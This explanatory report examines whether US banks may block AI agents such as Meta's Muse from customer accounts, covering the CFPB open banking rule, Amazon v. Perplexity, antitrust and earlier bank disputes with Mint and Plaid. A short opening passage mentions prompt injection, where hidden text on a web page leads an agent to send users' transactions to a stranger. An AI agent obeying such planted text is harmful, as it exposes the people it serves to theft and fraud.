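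If researchers found that hidden text on a web page makes an agent send its users' transactions to a stranger, a bank could refuse that agent until its maker fixed the problem. The bank could not easily defend refusing Muse for a flaw that it tolerated in a partner's agent. A general belief that AI agents are risky would probably be too vague to justify a refusal.

Prompt injection is a harder case because every agent is vulnerable to it to some extent. A bank that refused all agents for that reason would treat them alike, but it would also use a security exception to cancel the whole right. The bank could more easily defend testing each agent against the same set of attacks and publishing the pass mark.

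### Where the rule stands in December 2026

Kentucky's Forcht Bank and several banking trade groups challenged the rule in federal court there almost immediately. They argued that Congress had given customers a right to their own data but had not required banks to deliver it to other companies. After a change of government, the CFPB largely took their side. In May 2025 it asked the court to cancel the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration*.

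Two months later the CFPB changed course and asked for a pause to write a new rule. Mondaq's *Reversing Course, CFPB Says It Will Issue Revised Open Banking Rule* quotes the bureau's explanation, "recent events in the marketplace". JPMorgan's plan to charge for data had become public that month.

In August 2025 the CFPB asked for comments on four subjects, including who may receive data on a consumer's behalf, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Reopens Its Open Banking Rule for Comment*. The bureau asked whether a representative must owe the customer a duty of loyalty. If it decides so, many of the companies that now connect agents to banks could lose their claim to the data.

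By November, the Kentucky court had barred the CFPB from enforcing the 2024 rule. The *Section 1033 Status Tracker* lists a law firm's report that the order was still in place in April 2026, when the first banks were originally due to comply.

The CFPB has been slow to replace its open banking rule. On 10 December 2025 it told the court that it would issue an interim rule, and that it expected its operating money to last only until the end of the year (National Law Review, *CFPB Signals It Will Issue Interim Open Banking Rule*, 2025). An interim rule could have taken effect without public comment, but the bureau then reportedly decided to take comments, according to Cooley's *Reports Suggest CFPB Plans Full Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking for Open Banking Rewrite*.

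Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) reported on 6 August that the CFPB had sent a new open banking proposal to the White House office that reviews regulations. Nobody outside government had yet seen the text. Berry (2026), in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, reported that experts expected either banks or fintech companies to sue, depending on how the new rule handled fees.

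After that review, the CFPB still has to publish the proposal, read the comments, issue a final rule and give banks time to comply. It is very unlikely to have done all of this between August and December. So the most likely position in December 2026 is that the 2024 rule remains on the books, the CFPB can't enforce it, and no final replacement exists.

A customer whose bank refuses her agent can do little herself, because courts have generally held that this part of the Dodd-Frank Act doesn't let individuals sue. When Citi lets an open banking provider read an account today, it does so mainly by choice.

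### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most relevant court decision so far is about shopping and comes from the Ninth Circuit, which covers nine western states including California. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the court as the first federal appeals court to consider how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, applies to AI agents.

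The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Perplexity declined to send a "user-agent string", a line of text that would have identified the assistant and let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising, according to a summary on Mondaq.

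To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity accessed its computers without authorization. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that it had. She granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, requiring Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected.

Chesney relied on a 2016 case in which the company Power Ventures had accessed Facebook accounts with their owners' permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit decided that Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users. On that reasoning, an Amazon customer's consent wasn't enough for Perplexity.

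The Ninth Circuit put Chesney's order on hold and overturned it on 4 August. In their opinion, which Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* quotes at length, the judges focused on who accessed Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and "whoever" means a person or an organization. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it could not have broken that law.

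On the evidence before them, the judges concluded that the customer, rather than Perplexity, was using Comet to access Amazon. Comet runs on her computer and sends requests to Amazon from there. Perplexity may receive screenshots and send the assistant instructions, but the judges did not think this amounted to entering Amazon's servers. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation of the law could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. Since Perplexity had probably not accessed the servers, they didn't need to decide whether it had authorization.

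Judge Milan Smith added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused to change the ruling on 10 September.

The decision protects the makers of some bank agents better than others. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) points out that the decision depends on where the software runs, and that agents are moving to their makers' machines. The judges left open whether a maker with more control over its agent could be the one accessing a site. If an agent logs in to a bank from its maker's data center with a password stored there, the maker looks more like Power Ventures than like Perplexity. A bank that had told the maker to stop might then have a better case than Amazon's.

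Wu would prefer judges to ask whom the agent was acting for, though no court has to use this test yet. A company whose agent checked a customer's balance at her request would share her right to access the account, wherever its servers were. It would lose that protection if it also used the session to collect data for its own products. This test would be more sensible for banks than one based on a computer's location, although they would often need the agent maker's records to apply it.

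In an amended complaint on 21 September, Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If the accusation concerns where the agent's requests come from, it challenges the fact the August decision depended on.

### Why the ruling doesn't give agents a right to enter

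The CFAA lets a website's owner sue an intruder. If the owner loses, the visitor isn't liable under that law but doesn't gain a right to access the site, so the owner can still refuse later visits.

The Ninth Circuit made the same point in a footnote, saying that its decision "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access" to its site through its terms for users. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the footnote in comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). The judges also left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as tort law, which covers wrongs outside a contract.

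Amazon relied on its terms when it blocked Muse seven weeks later. Constantin reports that customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorized AI agent was violating the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. A bank can likewise forbid outside agents in its account agreement and block the ones it detects. It might also sue an agent's maker for persuading customers to break that agreement, which is one of the questions the August decision did not address.

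Closing the customer's account is the harshest option. Wu found no sign in the court record that Amazon had closed the account of anyone who used Perplexity's assistant, although Amazon's terms allow it. Banks have at least as much reason to hesitate, since the customer would take her deposits with her.

The ruling may even leave customers slightly more exposed to lawsuits. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users, since they are the ones who accessed its site. A bank customer who logs in with her own password probably doesn't violate the CFAA just by using software the bank forbids. In *Van Buren*, a 2021 case about a police officer who looked up a license plate for money, the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to enter a database doesn't violate the CFAA by using it for a forbidden purpose. But the customer could still breach her contract with the bank.

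State law sometimes requires a bank to deal with a person the customer has chosen. In many states, a bank can be liable for rejecting a valid power of attorney without a good reason. Those laws depend on the chosen person accepting legal duties to the customer. Software can't accept such duties, and an AI company might not want to take on the duties of a human attorney-in-fact for millions of users.

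### Blocks by several banks at once

US competition law generally lets a company choose its business partners, as long as it decides independently. Competitors that agree to shut someone out can violate the Sherman Act, the main federal competition law. The October blocks came within days of each other, which raises the question of whether the banks coordinated.

Similar decisions made at about the same time are not enough to prove an agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* in 2007 that a lawsuit must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just that companies behaved alike. Muse's launch had just presented all the banks with the same problem, which is an obvious innocent explanation for their similar decisions. Their policies also differ, which would be a little surprising if they had agreed on one.

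A plaintiff could answer that a bank blocking agents alone might lose customers who like Muse to a competitor, so each bank would want the others to block them too. This argument is weaker because a bank that expects to lose money on password logins has a reason to stop them whatever its competitors do. The Wall Street executives' contact with the Federal Reserve doesn't supply the missing evidence of an agreement either, because courts give companies wide protection when they lobby the government together. Messages in which banks promised one another to keep Muse out would be evidence of one.

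A claim against one bank would face other difficulties. Even JPMorgan, the largest bank, holds just over a tenth of US deposits, so it is far from a monopoly. An agent's maker could argue that each bank controls the only way into its customers' accounts, but courts are usually reluctant to treat one company's customers as a separate market.

Since 1970, a federal law specific to banks has also generally forbidden them to provide a service on the condition that the customer not buy another service from a competitor. A plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the bank has a monopoly. Blocking Muse from the bank's website probably isn't such a condition, since the customer can still use Muse elsewhere. A bank that closed accounts because their owners used a competitor's financial agent would be taking a bigger legal risk.

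The risk grows if banks choose their partners jointly. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a gas burner maker complained that gas utilities refused to supply gas for burners without their trade association's seal of approval. The company said that the association's tests were not objective and that competing burner makers influenced them. The Supreme Court let the case proceed.

A registry of approved agents could raise the same complaint if banks ran it, denied account access to any agent rejected from it, and sold agents themselves. Banks can lawfully share a safety test, but they would be wise to publish the criteria, let outsiders run the tests, allow appeals and leave each bank free to admit an agent that failed. The banks' lawyers may therefore prefer that each bank keep its own list.

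### The decisions that would settle it

The main official processes began before the blocks. US lawmakers discussed AI agents that move money on 2 September, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026). That was six weeks before JPMorgan's announcement, and the CFPB's proposal had by then been in preparation for a year. The regulators' reported review of banks' liability policies concerns who bears the losses, not whether a bank must admit an agent.

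Whether banks may refuse an agent read access depends mostly on how the CFPB defines "representative" in its new rule and whether judges accept that definition. A broad definition would stop Citi from limiting data to "certain" providers without a specific reason, while a narrow one would let banks choose which providers get data, or refuse all of them.

To settle the question for agents that log in with passwords, an appeals court would need to rule on an agent that runs on its maker's servers. If the maker counts as the one entering the bank's computers, a bank can threaten it with anti-hacking law as well as block it. Amazon's amended complaint could lead to an earlier answer to the related question of how far a website's terms bind a company that never agreed to them but whose users did.

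Neither decision would require a bank to carry out an agent's payment. Section 1033 is about information, so a duty to accept payment instructions would probably have to come from Congress. Congress would have to decide which companies qualify, what security reasons justify a refusal, and who refunds the customer when a payment goes wrong. Until Congress creates such a duty, a US bank can generally refuse to let an outside agent move money, as long as it makes that decision on its own.

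## What happened when banks blocked earlier finance apps

US banks were mostly free to refuse outside finance apps too, and several did, starting in 2015. In the best-known cases, the bank eventually shared data again, after about a week in 2015 and after almost five years in PNC's dispute with Plaid. But those apps mainly read accounts, so their history is a better guide to whether banks will let agents see a balance than to whether they will let agents move money.

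### The 2015 interruptions

In late 2015, 2.5 million people a day used Mint, a budgeting service owned by the software company Intuit. Mint collected their transactions by logging in to their bank accounts with their passwords. In October, some Bank of America customers could no longer see their accounts through Mint or Quicken, according to Business Insider's *Big banks are firing out a warning shot to personal-finance startups* (2015). JPMorgan and Wells Fargo cut off Mint and similar services at about the same time.

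The banks said they blocked the apps mainly because of the load on their computers. In the Associated Press' *Banks, At Odds With Personal Finance Sites, Disrupt Service*, they said Mint requested new data so often that the banks had to choose between serving it and keeping their own websites running. They also worried that criminals could steal the passwords Mint held. But a few banks admitted that their own poor budgeting tools had helped Mint grow. Money's *Big Banks Are Attacking Personal Finance Apps Like Mint* adds that JPMorgan and Wells Fargo cut off only aggregators that weren't their partners, and that some big banks' partners competed with Mint.

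Customers lost access for about a week, according to Associations Now's *Banking, Consumer Groups Battle Over Mint.com* (2015), or a few days, according to Money. The banks then restored access. None of these reports mentions Mint giving up anything in return, and Mint kept using passwords.

Banks had also raised liability before. Capital One let the apps in but warned customers that it wasn't "liable for any resulting damages or losses" if an app was breached. Lauren Saunders of the National Consumer Law Center responded to such arguments by saying that customers who give Mint their passwords don't give it permission to make transfers, so they should keep their protection if a hacker steals the passwords. Her argument is weaker for an agent like Muse, because customers who ask it to pay their bills do give it that permission.

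### The JPMorgan and Intuit agreement

JPMorgan and Intuit settled their dispute on 25 January 2017, about 14 months after the interruptions. Their joint announcement, published by Intuit (2017), describes an API that would give Mint, TurboTax and QuickBooks a token in place of the customer's password. Customers could choose which accounts to share and turn off access later.

Intuit gave up password logins at Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, starting with new Mint users, and promised never to sell Chase customers' data. *Chase, Mint reach deal for faster, more secure data-sharing* (Sweet, 2017) reports that the agreement had no financial component.

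The agreement addressed most of JPMorgan's complaints. Dimon had written in a shareholder letter that he was "extremely concerned" about how much data these services collected, and Mint could keep collecting it from people who hadn't opened the app in months. The API let the bank limit what Intuit took, moved the traffic off Chase's website, and gave Intuit a faster and more reliable connection. Nine days later, Wells Fargo announced a similar arrangement, according to Reuters' *Wells Fargo and Intuit Reach Agreement on Customer Information Sharing* (2017).

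JPMorgan signed with Plaid in October 2018 and warned in the same announcement that it would start blocking heavy traffic from servers it didn't recognize. According to the Daily Herald's *Big banks' clampdown on data puts Silicon Valley apps on alert*, it was the first large US bank to give such a warning publicly. Controlled access and blocking went together, because once JPMorgan had an API to offer, it could more easily block everyone who didn't use it.

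### Cushion, an early app that acted for customers

The closest precedent for Muse may be a small startup called Cushion. Its chatbot, Fee Fighter, logged in to customers' accounts and disputed fees. In just over a year, it won them almost $1 million in refunds.

In late 2018, a large bank asked the finance app Cushion for its server addresses, saying it wanted to keep its systems from flagging them as suspicious. Weeks later, the bank warned that it might block the servers. The Daily Herald reports that the bank urged Cushion to connect through an approved aggregator instead, but Cushion's founder, Paul Kesserwani, feared that the app would then be able to see fees but not dispute them.

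Kesserwani said that companies like his would have "no problem bypassing any blocking attempts", and some other apps were already disguising their servers' addresses. He was also negotiating with several banks. The bank had a security reason to object to Cushion's password logins, but it was also losing fee income to the app.

### PNC, Plaid and Venmo

PNC's dispute lasted much longer. In October 2019, the bank stopped Plaid from collecting PNC customers' account and routing numbers, according to CyberScoop's *Venmo and PNC Bank are fighting over third-party data access*. Venmo, PayPal's app for sending money to friends, relied on Plaid to link bank accounts. PYMNTS's *PNC Blocks Venmo, Tells Users To Switch To Zelle* cites a newspaper figure that about 14% of PNC's 6.5 million online customers, or roughly 900,000 people, used apps that Plaid supported.

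PNC's reason was fraud. Karen Larrimer, its head of retail banking, said in American Banker's *Why PNC’s friction with Venmo is not likely to go away soon* that the bank had seen more fraud, generally from aggregators. PNC wasn't liable for it but found it expensive to sort out. Plaid replied that it already had secure connections with several other banks and that PNC was an outlier.

Some customers suspected a different motive, because PNC's customer service had suggested they try Zelle, a payment app that PNC partly owns. Larrimer said this was one employee's reply, not the bank's policy. But according to WHYY's *PNC customers frustrated over restricted access to third party payment apps*, a business owner showed reporters a message with the same suggestion, so PNC may have given the advice more than once.

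PNC customers could get back into Venmo by typing in their account details and waiting a couple of days for verification. Neither of the two affected Venmo customers WHYY interviewed had learned this from PNC. A third customer, who used Plaid to connect to Mint and other services, contacted the bank three times, closed his account and moved to an online bank.

PNC sued Plaid in 2020, accusing it of copying the look of the bank's login page so that customers would enter their passwords. They settled the case with a data-sharing agreement, which PNC (2024) announced on 20 September 2024, almost five years after the block. Plaid agreed to get PNC customers' data through an API instead of using their passwords. Akoya, which PNC and other large banks partly own, runs the API.

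Five years is probably not typical, because most of the delay was specific to Plaid. PNC already had agreements with several other aggregators in 2019, so it was willing to share data through an API. But this dispute, which took the longest of the three to resolve, was also the closest to moving money, because a company needs account and routing numbers to pull money out of an account.

### From passwords to APIs

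FDX's standard reached 5.26 million consumers by its first anniversary in 2019, according to FF News' *Financial Data Exchange announces widespread adoption of U.S. open-banking AP* (2019). In April, FDX (2026) gave the latest count as more than 114 million connected customer accounts. One person can have several accounts, so the number of people has grown less than the figures suggest. The April figure may also be a year old, because FDX's *114 Million Reasons to Keep Moving Forward on Industry-Led Standard* reported the same total from a survey in spring 2025.

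FDX said in 2025 that tens of millions of consumers and small businesses in North America were still sharing their logins. In September of that year, Plaid said 80% of its data collection used APIs or was moving to them.

The 2015 blocks did little to end password sharing, since Mint went back to it within days. Apps moved away from it when banks gave them an alternative, although the threat of being blocked probably made them more willing to switch. Most US banks have so far threatened to block agents that pay bills without offering them an alternative.

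### JPMorgan starts charging for data

Aggregators had been getting JPMorgan customers' data for free. In July 2025 the bank sent them lists of fees that would have cost the industry hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access* (2025). JPMorgan said it had invested heavily in a secure system. The CFPB's 2024 rule would have prohibited such fees, but the rule was already in doubt.

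Aggregators and fintech companies at first refused to negotiate. In September, Plaid agreed to pay JPMorgan for access to customer data, and by mid-November Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya had too. The four account for more than 95% of outside apps' requests for the bank's customer data, according to Payment Expert's *JPMorgan Chase to charge fintechs for customer data access* (2025). JPMorgan accepted a lower fee than it first proposed and made concessions on how it handles requests, according to Biswas's *JPMorgan secures deals with fintech aggregators over fees to access data* (2025).

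The companies haven't published the price, but American Banker's *JPMorganChase reaches deal to charge Plaid for customer data* cites people familiar with Plaid's agreement who put it at fractions of a cent per request. JPMorgan received 1.89 billion requests in June 2025. At that volume, a fee of a tenth of a cent per request would bring in about $23 million a year, and collecting $300 million a year would require about 1.3 cents per request. The reported price therefore fits the account that JPMorgan settled for much less than it had wanted.

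A fee this small wouldn't stop an agent from reading an account, but it would make needlessly frequent requests expensive. At a tenth of a cent per request, an agent that checks a balance once a day would cost its maker 37 cents a year. One that checks every five minutes, as in FDX's example of data harvesting, would cost $105. The fee would therefore encourage makers to have their agents take less data, which also helps the customer's privacy.

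JPMorgan's first price list set higher rates for payments companies, and one person familiar with it said that some fees would exceed a company's revenue from a transaction by as much as 1,000%. A bank that set similar fees for write access could keep agents from paying bills without banning them.

Large agent makers would probably cope better with data fees than small ones. Laura Huntley, a consultant at FTI Consulting, warned in Bloomberg Government's *JPMorgan-Plaid Data Fee Deal Shifts Open Banking Battlefield* (2025) that high fees would make it harder for small fintech companies to enter the market. Plaid has said it won't pass JPMorgan's charges on to its clients, which protects small companies for now. But other banks may start charging too, and the CFPB is moving to lift the ban on fees, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026).

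Intuit paid nothing for its connection in 2017. In 2025, aggregators relied on JPMorgan's API and had few good alternatives when the bank asked them to pay. A company that gives up password logins today in return for a free channel for AI agents could face the same demand later, so it would be sensible to set the price in the contract at the start.

### Britain and the European Union

European law leaves less to negotiation. Banks in the EU must accept payment orders from licensed companies and let them read accounts, and Britain largely kept both rules after leaving. The companies don't need a contract with the bank, and the bank generally can't charge them for the basic connection.

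A company that only reads data can register under lighter rules. One that starts payments needs a full license, which requires at least €50,000 in capital, secure systems, and insurance or a similar guarantee. It may not hold the customer's money or change the amount or the payee. It also has to identify itself to the bank each time, which most agents that use passwords in the United States don't do.

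Suppose a customer in Dublin uses a licensed app to pay a €180 electricity bill. The app sends the order to her bank, which asks her to prove who she is in two ways, for example with her phone and a fingerprint. Her approval is valid only for that amount and payee, so if the app changed €180 to €1,800, the bank would have to ask her again.

Requiring customers to approve every payment would defeat the purpose of many agents. Britain has a partial solution called variable recurring payments, in which the customer approves limits once and a licensed company can send payments within them. Britain's competition regulator made the nine largest banks offer this for transfers between a customer's own accounts, including savings accounts with other providers. An agent could therefore move idle cash to an account with a better rate without asking each time. Banks and payments companies have been working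 to extend the system to household bills.

If a customer didn't authorize a payment, her bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day, even if an outside company started the payment. If that company was at fault, it must then compensate the bank. The customer can lose at most €50, or £35 in Britain, unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. In the United States, carelessness doesn't increase her share of the loss.

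These refunds don't cover payments she authorized, including a wrong bill that an agent prepared and she confirmed with her fingerprint. Britain gives more protection against scams. Since October 2024, banks there have generally had to refund people tricked into sending money, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. A customer who approved a forged plumbing invoice might get her money back this way, but if she approved a real invoice twice, she would have to ask the plumber for a refund.

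By mid-2025, Britain had about 15 million open banking users, who made around 30 million payments a month through it. That was less than 1% of the roughly four billion payments of all kinds that people and businesses there make each month. Requiring banks to accept payment orders made these payments possible, but they did not become popular, partly because cards already work well.

The European rules predate today's AI agents. They license companies, so Meta could apply for a license or work with a company that has one, but a customer running an open-source agent on her own laptop could not. A license also doesn't show that an agent can resist prompt injection. Under these rules, a bank that refuses a licensed company has to report the refusal to the regulator, while a US bank has no such duty when it blocks Muse.

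### How far the comparison with agents holds

For read access, the earlier dispute is fairly similar to the one over agents. The banks objected to password sharing, heavy traffic and loss of control over data, and APIs reduced all three problems. Agents can now use the same connections. Banks had no common standard for these connections in 2015, and FDX didn't exist until 2018, so there is less reason for a long delay today.

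The comparison is much weaker for payments. More than 100 million accounts now use APIs, but even after years of sharing data safely, most North American banks still haven't built write access for outside companies. Cushion's experience also suggests that an app can gain an approved connection but lose the ability to do what its customers wanted.

Letting a budgeting app in too early may expose private data, but an AI agent that can make payments can lose customers' money within minutes. The bank also has less idea what an agent will do, because its purpose can change with each request, while Intuit could tell JPMorgan what Mint would do with a list of transactions. These differences justify a longer wait and tighter limits than Mint faced.

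Banks may also have more business to lose this time. Hedges argues that earlier challengers, from money-market funds to Venmo, each took one product or channel, while an agent could replace the bank's own app as the place where customers manage their money. If he is right, banks will bargain harder over agents than they did over Mint. He also notes that every earlier threat fell short of its hype, and this one could too.

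Apps may usually have fared worse than the well-known disputes suggest. Intuit and Plaid were large enough to attract press coverage and negotiate for years. A startup that lost its connection could have closed without many people hearing about it. The record is therefore more encouraging for Meta, whose agent has millions of users, than for a small company building a similar one.

History gives the least reason to expect banks to voluntarily allow transfers to a customer's own savings account elsewhere. The large British banks let licensed companies make these transfers because a regulator ordered them to, and no US regulator has issued such an order.
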